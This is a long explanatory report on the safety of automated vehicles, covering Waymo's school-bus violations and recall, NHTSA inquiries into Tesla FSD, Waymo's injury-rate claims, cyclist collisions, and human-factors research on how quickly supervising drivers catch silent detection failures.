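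Later cases leave no such doubt. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* reports that Waymo had received a 20th citation in Austin by 1 December. The school district said this one came after the fix. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* describes a 19 December video of a Waymo slowing but not fully stopping while an adult and a child cross in front of it. By then, bus cameras had recorded at least 22 cases, seven of them with children visible. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* puts the total at 24 by mid-January.

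The district had asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses. NHTSA's director of defects investigation, Topka, asked the company in writing whether it had stopped or planned to. CBS News quotes a district spokesman as saying that Waymo refused.

### The remote assistant's answer

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus on 12 January 2026, then drove past it on human advice. The bus had stopped to pick up students on a road with two lanes in each direction, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. The Waymo, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. It sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Michigan, a person who advises the car but does not drive it. The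 assistant answered no, and the car drove past the stop arms.

Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo moved. That gives some support to Waymo's claim, reported by Republic World, that its cars behave better around school buses than people do, but one bus stop is not enough to establish it. Testing the claim would require comparing the share of school bus encounters that end in a violation for Waymo's cars and for human drivers on the same routes. Waymo said its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week. The bus cameras also record other vehicles, so the districts may already have much of the data.

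The software moved the car by itself in the fault that led to the recall, whereas in this case it waited and requested help, and the assistant made the mistake. Correcting the software's prediction of the bus would therefore not have prevented this violation. A company can repair the cause it found and still see the same dangerous behaviour from another cause, which it would miss if it tested the fix only in situations like the original ones.

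On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's finding that "a majority of incidents" came after the date of the remedy. The query will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026 (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

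The fix may have reduced incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks, from mid-September to mid-November, while roughly 38 school weeks may have passed between the fix and the query. If the weekly number of incidents had fallen by three-quarters, slightly more would still have occurred after the fix than before it (38 × 0.25 = 9.5, against 9). Growth in Waymo's driving would push the later number up further. The total number of incidents would help in judging the fix, but Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA's filing marks it as confidential. The public record does show that the violations continued for at least two months after Waymo said it had updated every car.

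### Tesla's FSD in reduced visibility

Crashes, including one that killed a pedestrian, led NHTSA to investigate FSD in glare, dust and similar conditions. The car that struck the pedestrian was a 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla FSD has been an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million cars since March 2026. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the fatal crash is one of nine under review. Tesla had meanwhile updated the software meant to recognise when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras, but the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

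In other crashes, FSD failed to detect or keep track of vehicles ahead. This makes it more likely that it also failed to detect the pedestrian, who would have been a smaller target for the cameras. We would need the times from the car's log to know what happened in that crash.

Nine is also probably an undercount. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting during part of the period. Dividing nine by 3.2 million cars doesn't give a useful measure of risk either, because it leaves out how far each car drove with FSD on and how much of that driving was in glare or fog.

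In the latest reported step, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests on 2 July 2026, with answers due by 12 August. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the website Electrek, says that the agency wants everything connected with an internal Tesla document whose title translates as "Radar saves us". Tesla had removed the forward radar from two models in 2021. The requests also cover a 2024 change that turned the warning about impaired cameras from red to yellow and removed its sound. If the report is accurate, drivers could more easily overlook the warning even when the system recognised the problem. An engineering analysis normally comes before a decision to seek a recall or close the case, and no recall had been reported at that stage.

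On the same day as those requests, NHTSA closed a separate inquiry into Teslas that braked for no apparent reason. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), the agency cited a low demonstrated hazard. The decision fits the earlier argument that a needless stop usually does much less harm than a miss. But a system set to brake far more readily would make more needless stops, and the decision does not show that the hazard would stay low in that case.

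### Waymo's injury rates

Counting failures cannot show whether a driverless fleet injures more or fewer people than human drivers would on the same roads. For that, researchers divide the crashes of each by the miles driven:

reduction = 1 − (Waymo crashes per mile / human crashes per mile)

In December 2025, Waymo put the reduction at 92% for crashes that injure pedestrians and 91% for crashes with serious injuries, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Waymo's claim of "twelve times fewer" pedestrian injury crashes is the same figure, since one-twelfth as many crashes is a reduction of about 92%. In a 2025 analysis of its first 56.7 million driverless miles, Waymo also reported a 92% reduction for pedestrians, but a smaller one of 82% for cyclists.

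The mileage behind these figures is large for automated driving. Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and, at two million miles a week, would have passed 200 million by the autumn of 2026. But injuries to pedestrians are rare enough for chance to affect the results. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers would have had 50 crashes that injured pedestrians over the same distance and Waymo had four. The reduction would be 92%, but with only four events the 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from 1.1 to 10.2, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 80% to 98%. A benefit can therefore be well established while its exact size remains uncertain. An estimate for cyclists has a wider interval if it rests on fewer crashes.

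Pedestrian deaths are even rarer than injuries. Motor vehicles kill about 7,300 pedestrians a year in the United States over about 3.2 trillion miles, or roughly one per 440 million miles. A fleet with no pedestrian deaths would need to drive about three times that distance, 1.3 billion miles, to show with 95% confidence that its rate was below the national average. The distance would be shorter if the fleet were compared with city streets that have a higher death rate. Waymo's record on injuries therefore cannot yet be used to draw conclusions about deaths.

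The headline comparison, which Waymo produced itself, also depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo's cars work mainly in cities, where there are more people to hit, so an average that includes rural motorways would make them look worse than they are. Human drivers fail to report many minor crashes, while Waymo must report its own, which also counts against the company unless the analyst corrects for it. But Waymo decides where its cars operate and can keep them off roads or out of weather that they handle badly, which works in its favour. A fair benchmark has to cover similar roads and conditions.

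NPR reports that analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. *What experts say about LA's autonomous cars and their safety record* (Perez, 2026) also describes the record as improving, with caveats.

An injury rate is the best single measure of harm so far, but it responds slowly to a new fault. A bad software release can be on the road for weeks before the fault injures anybody. None of the 24 school-bus violations in Austin injured anyone, so none changed the injury rate. The Santa Monica collision did add an injury, but unless the analysis separates injuries by severity, it counts the same whether the car hit the girl at 6 mph or 14 mph.

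These results don't extend to FSD. Waymo's cars use lidar and radar as well as cameras, and they drive without a human supervisor in areas the company has selected. A Tesla driver can switch FSD on in many more places and is supposed to correct its mistakes, so FSD's crash rate measures the driver and the software together.

### Cyclists and scooter riders

Field evidence about riders comes mostly from single cases. In May 2025, Amazon's driverless-taxi company Zoox recalled its software after a collision with an electric-scooter rider in San Francisco. By Zoox's account, its empty vehicle had braked to yield at a junction when the scooter ran into it at low speed. The rider fell beside the vehicle, which then moved off and completed its turn without touching the rider again.

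Zoox's vehicle had already braked before the first impact, so that impact does not suggest that its system missed the rider. The danger came afterwards, when the vehicle moved with a person lying next to it. Cruise's taxi made a similar and far more harmful mistake in 2023. In both cases, the vehicle should have stayed still until someone had checked.

A Waymo collision in San Francisco in February 2024 was more like the one in Santa Monica. A cyclist was following a large truck through a four-way stop, and the driverless car pulled out after the truck had passed. Waymo said the truck had hidden the cyclist and the car braked hard when he came into view. The car still hit him, causing minor scratches. As with the girl, a faster detector could have helped only after he emerged. Waiting another second to see behind the truck would probably have avoided the collision.

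## How a driver notices that the car has not seen someone

The driverless Waymo that pulled out in front of a cyclist in San Francisco had nobody inside who could stop it. The driver of a partially automated car can stop it, but in a silent failure the car gives no warning, so the driver can tell that it has not detected someone only from how it moves.

The driver must see the person, notice that the car is not reacting, decide to intervene, and then brake or steer. Someone driving an ordinary car has an easier task, because they know that it will not slow down until they press the brake. A supervising driver has usually watched the software brake for many other people and expects it to brake for this one too. When it does not, they cannot tell at first whether it has missed the person or is about to brake.

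### When the failure becomes visible

In the opening example, the cyclist is 40 m ahead of the car, which is closing on her at 9.7 m/s. If software that has detected her brakes at a comfortable 3 m/s², the car needs a gap of 15.8 m to slow to her speed, so it can wait 2.5 seconds before braking. During that time, a car that has detected the cyclist may behave exactly like one that has not.

A driver who waits to see whether the car brakes then has too little room to stop. Only 15.8 m is left, and even a driver with a one-second delay needs 16.5 m. In theory the driver had 2.4 seconds to notice the failure, but that time runs out just before there is any sign of it.

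If the software normally brakes at a rate b and the driver can brake at a rate a, the time between the moment when a working car would start to brake and the last moment when the driver's brakes can take hold is

t = (v/2)(1/b − 1/a)

where v is the closing speed. For the cyclist, t is 0.9 seconds, and the driver's whole response has to fit into it. For a pedestrian standing in the path of a car at 50 km/h, t is 1.3 seconds. It rises to 2.5 seconds if the software normally brakes at 2 m/s² instead of 3, because a car that usually brakes early and gently makes it obvious sooner when it is not going to brake. Real systems vary their braking from one encounter to the next, which makes the absence of braking harder still to interpret.

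### A two-second response

Most figures for drivers' reaction times come from people who were steering and braking themselves. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (Paula, Bauder and colleagues, 2023) gives 0.8 to 1.3 seconds as the usual braking reaction time in an urgent and surprising event. It also cites a study in which drivers took 1.0 to 1.5 seconds longer when partial automation failed to react to a braking vehicle ahead. Adding the two ranges gives 1.8 to 2.8 seconds, so a response time of two seconds is near the fast end for a supervising driver.

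At 50 km/h, a car with that response time and braking of 7 m/s² needs

13.9 × 2 + 13.9²/(2 × 7) = 27.8 + 13.8 ≈ 42 m

The table shows how the distance changes with the driver's response time. The last column is for a pedestrian who steps out 30 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h.

| Response time | Distance to stop from 30 km/h | Distance to stop from 50 km/h | Speed at the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
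| 1 s | 13 m | 28 m | Stops short |
| 1.5 s | 17 m | 35 m | 29 km/h |
| 2 s | 22 m | 42 m | 46 km/h |
| 3 s | 30 m | 55 m | 50 km/h |

Half a second can turn a near miss into a serious collision. At 30 km/h, a driver who took two seconds to react would still stop 8 m short of the same pedestrian.

Steering can be quicker than braking, but automation delays it too. In their own simulator experiment, Paula and colleagues had 32 drivers supervise a car that crossed into the oncoming lane on a bend. This behaviour came from road tests of a Volkswagen and a Tesla, in which the warning to take over appeared only after the car had crossed the centre line. None of the drivers kept the car in its lane. They took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds to steer, compared with the 0.6 to 1.2 seconds usual in manual driving, partly because they first had to put their hands back on the wheel.

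### Looking at the hazard and still waiting

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) found in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* that a driver can crash even with their eyes on the hazard and their hands on the wheel. So the response times above may not mean that the driver's main problem is looking away or having their hands in their lap.

In three test-track experiments, 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable system while following another car. After 30 minutes, the car ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the automation did not react to it. Reminders to supervise the system kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Despite those reminders and explicit instructions about the system's limits, 21 of 76 drivers (28%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 39%) crashed while looking at the object.

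The drivers who crashed had seen the object but had not understood that they needed to act. They said they had expected the car to respond. Victor and colleagues conclude that a driver's engagement depends on understanding the need to act, as well as on where they look and whether they hold the wheel.

It is hard to attribute the result to drivers having their hands off the wheel. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, analysed what appear to be the same 76 drivers and found that requiring hands on the wheel made no difference to their response. They also report that high trust went with a delayed response. Ljung Aust (2020), in *How do we know the driver is in the loop*, reported trust ratings separately for the 21 drivers who crashed and the 55 who did not. The link between trust and delay is only an association, and crashing may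 well change how a driver answers questions about trust.

*Great expectations* (Engström, Bärgman and colleagues, 2017) offers a theory that would explain why supervising drivers wait to brake. It proposes that people drive by predicting what will happen and acting to reduce the gap between their predictions and what they perceive. When a pedestrian steps out, someone driving for themselves predicts a collision and brakes to prevent it. A supervising driver predicts that the car will brake, and has no evidence against that prediction until the car fails to slow down.

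As a car approaches a person, the person's image grows in the driver's view, which researchers call looming. In some models of response time, the driver adds up the looming over time and acts when the total reaches a threshold. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) describes a version for failures of adaptive cruise control, in which the driver ignores the looming they expect from a working car. That version reproduced the longer reaction times of drivers using the system.

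When a car fails to brake for a pedestrian, the driver at first sees only slightly more looming than expected. After half a second of braking at 3 m/s², a car would be only 1.5 m/s slower and less than half a metre farther back than if it had not braked, so the pedestrian would look almost the same size. The driver may feel the lack of deceleration before seeing it, but many simulators do not move and so cannot reproduce that feeling. In the Volvo experiments, which used a real car, more than a quarter of the drivers still reacted too late or not at all.

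Telling drivers about a limitation in advance does not seem to solve the problem either. Paula and colleagues also tested how drivers responded when the car suddenly braked for no reason. Drivers could override the braking by pressing the accelerator, as the AutoWeek tester did near Amsterdam, but 25 of the 32 failed to do so. The researchers had given 16 of the drivers information like that in real owner's manuals, so at least nine of those who failed had been told about the system.

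A well-timed alert works much better. Pipkorn's (2021) overview of related test-track studies includes one in which a car ahead again moved aside to reveal a stationary object, but the system prompted the driver to take over 9 or 18 seconds before the car would have hit it. None of those drivers crashed. In *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022), 17 Volvo employees played a game on a tablet while the car drove itself towards a simulated road-work zone. The car prompted them to take over about 9 to 11 seconds before the first cone, and all of them did so in good time.

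The tablet players were paying far less attention to the road than the drivers who crashed into the bag or the car. But the request came early and made clear that they had to act. Because the studies differ in both the message and the time available, comparing them cannot separate the effects of the two on the improvement. A car cannot send such a request about a pedestrian it has not detected.

The Volvo experiments may overstate how many drivers would wait if the obstacle were a person. A garbage bag can look harmless, and drivers on a test track may assume that the researchers won't let them hit anything dangerous. A child in the road would probably alarm them sooner. But these drivers saw only half an hour of good performance, while an owner may spend months with a car and has no researchers giving reminders to watch the road.

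### How severity and mental load change the response

Mole and colleagues measured how quickly drivers respond to silent steering failures of different severity. They tested 20 staff and students at the University of Leeds, aged 20 to 32, and left one out of the analysis. The drivers sat in a fixed simulator and supervised a car steering itself round a bend at 29 km/h. During each 15-second run, the software began to steer slightly too much or too little, and the car drifted towards the edge of a 3 m wide road. The driver pulled a paddle behind the wheel to take over and then steered back. Each driver completed 192 runs. In half of them, the driver also had to listen for target letters, press a button on hearing one and keep count.

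The researchers defined severity by F, the time in seconds that the car would take to leave the road if nobody intervened. Without the listening task, the average time left when drivers took over was

T = 0.33 + 0.36F

Their response time was the difference between the two:

F − T = 0.64F − 0.33

In the most severe of the failures that the researchers repeated, the car would have left the road in 2.2 seconds. By this formula, drivers took over after 1.1 seconds, with 1.1 seconds left. When they had 4.7 seconds before the car left the road, they took over after 2.7 seconds, with 2.0 left. When they had 9.5 seconds, they took over after 5.8, with 3.8 left. Drivers therefore used almost two-thirds of each extra second they had in a milder failure before taking over.

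This pattern fits the idea that people add up evidence of a problem until they have enough to act on, since a slow drift provides less evidence each second. When the car has failed to detect a pedestrian, its path and speed look normal for the first few seconds, so the driver has no evidence to add up. By the time the error becomes visible, it is already severe.

Listening for letters made drivers respond 0.19 seconds later on average in the repeated failures. At 50 km/h, a car travels 2.6 m in that time. The task probably also made response times about 10% more variable, although the data are compatible with anything from a slight decrease to a 22% increase. Drivers who were listening steered about 12% less sharply when they took over with the same time left. A phone conversation might have similar effects. But the listening task kept drivers' eyes on the road, so the results don't apply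 to reading a message, which could cause a much longer delay.

Every driver in the experiment took over before the car left the road, and the car went off afterwards in only nine runs. Mole and colleagues then used these results to simulate a larger group of drivers, assuming that anyone who took over with less than half a second left would leave the road. For failures with an F of 2 seconds, the model predicts that 1.3% of cars would leave the road without the listening task and 4.4% with it. For failures slower than 4 seconds, the figures are around 0.5% and 1.5%.

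About 61% of the variation in the predicted takeovers came from the same driver responding differently from one time to the next, and 35% came from differences between drivers. Excluding habitually slow drivers would therefore leave most of the variation in place.

The predictions are also optimistic, as the researchers acknowledge. The experiment had no traffic, and every run contained a failure, so the drivers were waiting for one. Earlier research suggests that people who do not expect to take over need about a second longer. If the software stopped steering on a typical British motorway bend at 70 mph, the car would leave its lane in 2.7 seconds. The average driver in the experiment would take over with 1.3 seconds left, according to the formula. An unprepared driver, taking a second longer, would have 0.3 seconds left, which is below the half-second limit. With the extra second included,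 the model predicts that more than 75% of such failures would end with the car out of its lane, both on this bend and on a typical rural one.

That figure shows how little time even alert drivers had to spare. It is not an estimate of how often drivers crash, because it was extrapolated from a simulated car at 29 km/h to real roads at more than three times the speed. The experiment also involved only steering, so its results cannot be converted directly into the time a driver needs to brake for a pedestrian.

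### Sharing the steering wheel

A driver who is steering can predict where the car will go because they know how they have just turned the wheel. *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving* suggests that automation removes this prediction and leaves drivers less certain of the car's path. Drivers looked farther ahead when the car steered itself, perhaps to compensate. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* points out that where drivers look guides their hands in manual driving, but under automation their hands have nothing to do. One possible remedy is to keep the driver steering along with the software.

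George and colleagues compared two ways of dividing the steering between driver and software in their simulator at Delft. With shared steering, both apply force to the wheel continuously, and the driver can feel how the software is steering. With switching steering, the software steers alone until the driver turns the wheel with more than a very light force (0.2 newton metres). The driver then has complete control, and the software gradually resumes steering once the driver's force has stayed below that level for more than a second.

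Each of the 24 drivers wore a virtual-reality headset and made one run in full manual control, then eight automated runs in random order, four in each mode. A run lasted about 103 seconds. The car had to overtake nine vehicles travelling at 40 km/h while five others came the other way. The traffic included two motorcyclists, and the software steered towards one of them. The researchers varied that motorcyclist's position so that drivers could not learn where the failure would come.

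The drivers had been forewarned, so the experiment measured how people respond when they are ready to intervene, not how their behaviour changes over repeated drives. They could change only the car's path because its speed was fixed, whereas on a real road a driver could also brake and stay behind the motorcyclist.

The table compares the two modes. The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the results varied overall.

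| Measure | Switching steering compared with shared steering |
|---|---|
| Response time | 1.33 longer |
| Shortest time to collision | 0.35 shorter |
| Strongest force on the wheel | 0.57 higher |
| Number of takeovers | 1.37 fewer |
| Time spent in the opposite lane | 0.46 longer |

Drivers' measured responses came much sooner with shared steering. The published effects do not show how many seconds they gained, so they cannot be entered in the time budget above. The researchers also measured the response differently in the two modes. They used the moment when the driver took control from the software for switching steering, and the moment when the driver's force began to oppose the software's for shared steering. A driver who was holding the wheel firmly might oppose the software as soon as it started to turn towards the motorcyclist, without having noticed anything wrong.

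Time to collision is better evidence, because it does not depend on how the researchers detected a response. It also favoured shared steering, but by a much smaller margin (p = 0.03). Some of that advantage may be mechanical, since a firm grip on the wheel weakens a wrong turn even before the driver understands what is happening, though this would still help the motorcyclist.

A possible drawback of shared steering is that when the software is wrong, it keeps pushing the wheel towards the person while the driver tries to steer away, whereas switching steering lets go. Yet the strongest force drivers used was lower with shared steering, perhaps because they made smaller and earlier corrections. George and colleagues found no significant difference between the modes in how strongly the driver and the software worked against each other.

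After each run, the drivers rated the system on a ten-point scale. They rated shared steering higher for control, understanding the car, working with it, safety and trust. The researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory. Feelings of responsibility did not differ between the modes. Some drivers disliked the force of the wheel when it opposed what they wanted to do, and others found the changes of control in switching steering abrupt.

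Once the researchers accounted for steering mode, drivers who responded later tended to report feeling more in control. George and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that responding late requires a larger movement, which may feel more like being in charge than a series of small corrections. A driver's feeling of control is a poor guide to whether they would have reacted in time.

Requiring hands on the wheel made no difference in the Volvo experiments, but shared steering seems to have helped in Delft. The findings are compatible because a driver can rest their hands on a wheel for half an hour without steering. The Delft drivers came mostly from a university, however, and the researchers say their two modes were simple versions built for comparison. Shared steering might do little for a stationary pedestrian directly ahead, since the software would not be turning the wheel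 and the driver would feel nothing unusual through it.

### Showing the driver what the car has detected

A display of detected objects could, in principle, reveal a miss before the car fails to brake. In AAA's 2022 track tests, the Hyundai Santa Fe's display showed the cyclist 65 m later in one run than in another, a delay of almost five seconds at the closing speed of 48 km/h. A driver who noticed the cyclist was missing from the display could have used that time to brake.

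*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 48 drivers, aged 23 to 42, in a moving simulator. The drivers were split into four groups of 12, and half of each group drove by day and half at night. One group saw coloured boxes projected onto their view of the road around the objects that the car had detected, with blue for pedestrians. Another saw a projected green line marking the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds, with a shaded area for its safety margin. A third group saw both, and the fourth saw neither.

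Every driver encountered six silent failures, three of which involved pedestrians. In one, a pedestrian crossed against a red light in plain view. In the other two, a pedestrian came out from behind a parked vehicle or an advertising board. The remaining three involved cross-traffic, a parked car pulling out and a construction zone. When the system failed, it left out the box around the hazard, drew its planned path through the hazard, or did both, depending on the display.

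The paper's summary covers 218 of the 288 failures, and drivers took over in 186 of those 218 (about 85%). The type of display had no significant overall effect on whether drivers took over (p = 0.2). Lighting and visibility mattered much more. Drivers were less likely to take over at night, and when they did, they had about 0.6 seconds less to spare. They had about a second more when the hazard had been in view from the start than when it was hidden.

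Wang and colleagues nevertheless argue that the displays helped indirectly. Drivers who saw the boxes rated their awareness of the situation 0.61 points higher than drivers without a display, and drivers with higher ratings were more likely to take over. In a statistical model that linked these two steps, all three displays had a significant indirect benefit.

That argument is weaker than it looks. For the planned path, the estimated indirect benefit was 0.33 and the direct effect was −0.34, so the two nearly cancel out. The direct effect was too uncertain to count as evidence of harm, but the total shows no sign of a benefit either. The boxes look more encouraging, with an indirect benefit of 0.43 and a direct effect close to zero. However, drivers rated their awareness after each failure, when they already knew whether they had taken over. Someone who had just avoided a pedestrian might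 well feel they had been aware all along, and the researchers acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings. The paper is also inconsistent about whether drivers felt more or less aware at night.

The simulator paused as soon as the driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake pedal by more than 10% of its travel. The researchers counted this as a success, but the experiment did not test whether the intervention would have prevented a collision. Drivers had 1.1 seconds left on average. Even if a car at 50 km/h immediately brakes at 7 m/s², its stopping distance is as far as it would travel in 1.0 seconds at 50 km/h, so many of the later interventions would have been too late for braking alone.

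The displays that showed the planned path also made drivers trust the system more, by about 16 points for the path alone and 21 points for the path with boxes. These drivers, who had just watched the system fail, gave trust scores ranging from 0 to 91. If high trust delays the response, as the Volvo results suggest it may, a display that makes a system feel more reliable can also make its driver slower to correct it.

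Drivers who saw both the boxes and the path rated their awareness lower than those who saw only the boxes. Wang and colleagues suspect that the fuller display increased the drivers' workload, but they did not measure workload separately, so they cannot confirm this. They also give no record of where the drivers looked, which would be needed to tell whether anyone noticed a missing box.

A missing box is hard to notice because the boxes draw attention to the people the car has detected, and the driver has to search among them for somebody without one. Missing boxes may also be common on a busy street. If 20 pedestrians are in view and the software misses each of them independently in 3% of images, the rate for fully visible pedestrians on KITTI, at least one box is missing in 46% of images. Tracking would fill in many of the missing boxes, but most of those still missing would belong to people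 on the pavement. A driver who reacted to every missing box would keep braking unnecessarily, but learning to ignore them would remove the benefit of the display.

Displaying the car's planned path avoids this problem, because the driver can see the error directly when the path runs through a pedestrian. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which projecting the path onto the windscreen improved drivers' responses to silent failures. But the driver can see the conflict only once the displayed path reaches the pedestrian. The path also has to look different from the one shown when the car has detected the pedestrian and will brake later.

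The position of the display also affects where the driver looks. Wang and colleagues placed their markings over the road, which keeps the driver looking ahead, though the markings can still cover part of the scene or distract the driver from it. Many cars instead show detected objects on a screen below the windscreen. At 50 km/h, the car travels 14 m during a one-second glance at that screen, about the distance it needs to stop once the brakes are on. A driver who checks the screen to see whether the car has detected a pedestrian may therefore be left with too little room to brake for that person.

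## How drivers change speed, path and attention after repeated failures

The drivers in those experiments had little chance to learn where the car would fail, but an owner who drives the same streets every day has many. If the car fails to respond to two cyclists at dusk, that situation becomes a known weakness, meaning one in which the driver has learned, or been told, that the system tends to fail. Behavioural adaptation is the researchers' term for the lasting change in how people then drive or supervise. It can protect cyclists if the driver slows down at dusk, or endanger them if months of good performance lead the driver to stop watching.

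There seems to be no published experiment that records how drivers change speed and path as their car repeatedly fails to detect cyclists or pedestrians, though the search was limited and may have missed one. The Delft simulator study comes close, but George and colleagues fixed the car's speed and varied the motorcyclist's position to prevent learning. Nkusi and colleagues describe the lasting effects of silent failures as an open question. The available evidence comes from other kinds of automation weakness, from people driving without automation, and from drivers' own accounts.

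### What a driver can change

A driver who expects the car to miss someone can lower the set speed, brake early, move sideways, take over before reaching the person, look at the road for longer, or stop using the system. Speed is the easiest of these to put a number on. A supervising driver who takes two seconds to respond needs about 42 m to stop from 50 km/h. From 40 km/h (11.1 m/s), the distance is

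11.1 × 2 + 11.1²/(2 × 7) = 22.2 + 8.8 ≈ 31 m

If a pedestrian steps out 31 m ahead, a car travelling at 40 km/h stops just in time, but a car travelling at 50 km/h is still moving at 44 km/h when it reaches the pedestrian. Driving at the lower speed adds 18 seconds per kilometre.

The table compares this with other changes. It assumes that holding a foot over the brake saves half a second and someone driving by hand responds in one second.

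| What the driver does | Response time | Distance to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Supervises at 50 km/h | 2 s | 42 m |
| Supervises at 50 km/h, foot over the brake | 1.5 s | 35 m |
| Supervises at 40 km/h | 2 s | 31 m |
| Drives by hand at 50 km/h | 1 s | 28 m |
| Drives by hand at 40 km/h | 1 s | 20 m |

A lower speed helps no matter how slowly the driver reacts, whereas the other changes help only if the driver responds sooner. In Teslas and in the Munich simulator, touching the brake switches the automation off, so a driver who brakes early also takes over and no longer has to wait to see whether the car will brake.

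Drivers can also gain time by moving sideways. If the car passes a row of parked vehicles one metre farther out, a pedestrian stepping out between them at 1.4 m/s takes 0.7 seconds longer to reach the car's path. A car at 50 km/h travels 10 m in that time, about as much as the driver would gain by slowing to 40 km/h. But the driver can move over only when the next lane is clear.

Looking longer is the easiest change for drivers to make, but it is hard to estimate how much it helps, since 21 drivers in the Volvo experiments crashed while looking at the obstacle. Briefing drivers on the system's limits did not guarantee a response either. According to *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), 38% of participants did nothing when the car drifted into the next lane.

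A driver who stops using the system no longer depends on it to detect people, but also loses its help when it detects someone the driver has overlooked. Automatic emergency braking may still provide some of that help.

### Passing a cyclist whom the car will not steer around

The US Federal Highway Administration's *Effects of Vehicle Automation and Cooperative Driving Messaging on Driver Behavior* (2024) describes a simulator study of a weakness that drivers could anticipate. The car's lane centring kept it in the middle of the lane and did not steer around a cyclist, even when the car had detected the cyclist.

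Ninety-six drivers covered 14 km in a moving simulator, half driving manually and half supervising partial automation at 56 km/h. Each driver passed one cyclist where a bicycle lane ran beside the car's lane, and one where cars and bicycles shared a single wide lane. If the driver didn't intervene, the automated car would pass with about 0.9 m to spare beside the bicycle lane, but only 0.46 m in the shared lane. By April 2020, 33 US states and the District of Columbia had passed laws based on a minimum passing distance of three feet (0.91 m).

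Half the drivers in each group also received a message on the centre console, announced by a sound, shortly before the bicycle lane ended. The table shows how many drivers took over from the automation and the average distance the car moved away from the cyclist, starting from its position 61 m behind.

| Driving mode | Took over, bicycle lane | Took over, shared lane | Moved away, bicycle lane | Moved away, shared lane |
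|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, no message | – | – | 0.21 m | 0.50 m |
| Manual, message | – | – | 0.30 m | 0.74 m |
| Automated, no message | 58% | 88% | 0.38 m | 0.97 m |
| Automated, message | 50% | 91% | 0.21 m | 0.86 m |

About nine in ten drivers took over in the shared lane, although the researchers had expected them to let the automation pass too close. The remaining five or so of the 48 supervising drivers let the car pass at half the usual legal minimum. Even where the car would have left 0.9 m, at least half the drivers intervened, which suggests that many wanted to give the cyclist more room than the law requires.

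If the automated cars began in the middle of the shared lane, their average clearance was about 1.4 m without the message and 1.3 m with it. This calculation does not work for manual drivers, who chose their own position in the lane and may already have been farther from the cyclist when measurement began. Their smaller movements therefore do not necessarily mean that they passed closer.

Drivers moved over but barely slowed down. Average speeds were only about 1 km/h lower in the shared lane, which shortens a supervising driver's stopping distance by about a metre. Automation made no significant difference to speed. The shared lane had no oncoming traffic, so drivers could give the cyclist room without slowing, and the study gives little evidence of what they would do on a busy road.

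Supervising drivers also tended to move over more suddenly than manual drivers, perhaps because the software kept the car in the centre of the lane until they intervened. The researchers classed a move as abrupt if the car shifted more than 1 m sideways per 100 m travelled. At 56 km/h, that is a sideways speed of 0.16 m/s, much gentler than a swerve, but an average over the whole approach can hide a late swerve.

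Manual drivers who received the advance message moved 0.24 m farther from the cyclist in the shared lane than those who did not, but supervising drivers who received it moved 0.11 m less. The message made no significant difference to how many drivers took over. Timing may be part of the reason, because drivers reached the cyclist almost 5 km, or about five minutes, after the lane changed. According to the report's abstract, the message also made drivers look at the cyclist for longer in the shared lane. However, average looking times ranged from 1.7 to 2.4 seconds, and none of the differences between groups was statistically significant.

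These drivers could predict the problem from the car's steady path and the cyclist's position. Their high takeover rate shows that drivers will act on a weakness they can see coming, but it cannot be generalized to silent detection failures, which give no advance warning. Each part of the road had only one cyclist, so the study also could not show whether drivers learned from one pass to the next.

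### The cyclist's side of the pass

Oskina, Farah and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Assessment of the Interaction Between an Automated Vehicle and a Cyclist*, studied how 29 cyclists responded to a car that followed or overtook them. Before each ride, the researchers told the cyclist that the car was either automated or driven by a person, although a person always drove it. Closer passes increased both the risk cyclists reported and the risk researchers calculated from the movements of the car and the bicycle. These results support giving cyclists more room but do not show what distance they would accept, so the three-foot rule remains the closest available standard for judging the simulator drivers.

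Overtaking that the cyclists believed to be automated scored worse than manual overtaking on both measures. Calling the overtaking automated cannot by itself change the calculated risk, so the car or the cyclist must have moved differently in those rides, and the result doesn't isolate the effect of distrust. The study also found that cyclists rode faster and closer to the kerb the longer the car interacted with them. A cautious driver who stays behind a cyclist for a long time may therefore put pressure on the cyclist.

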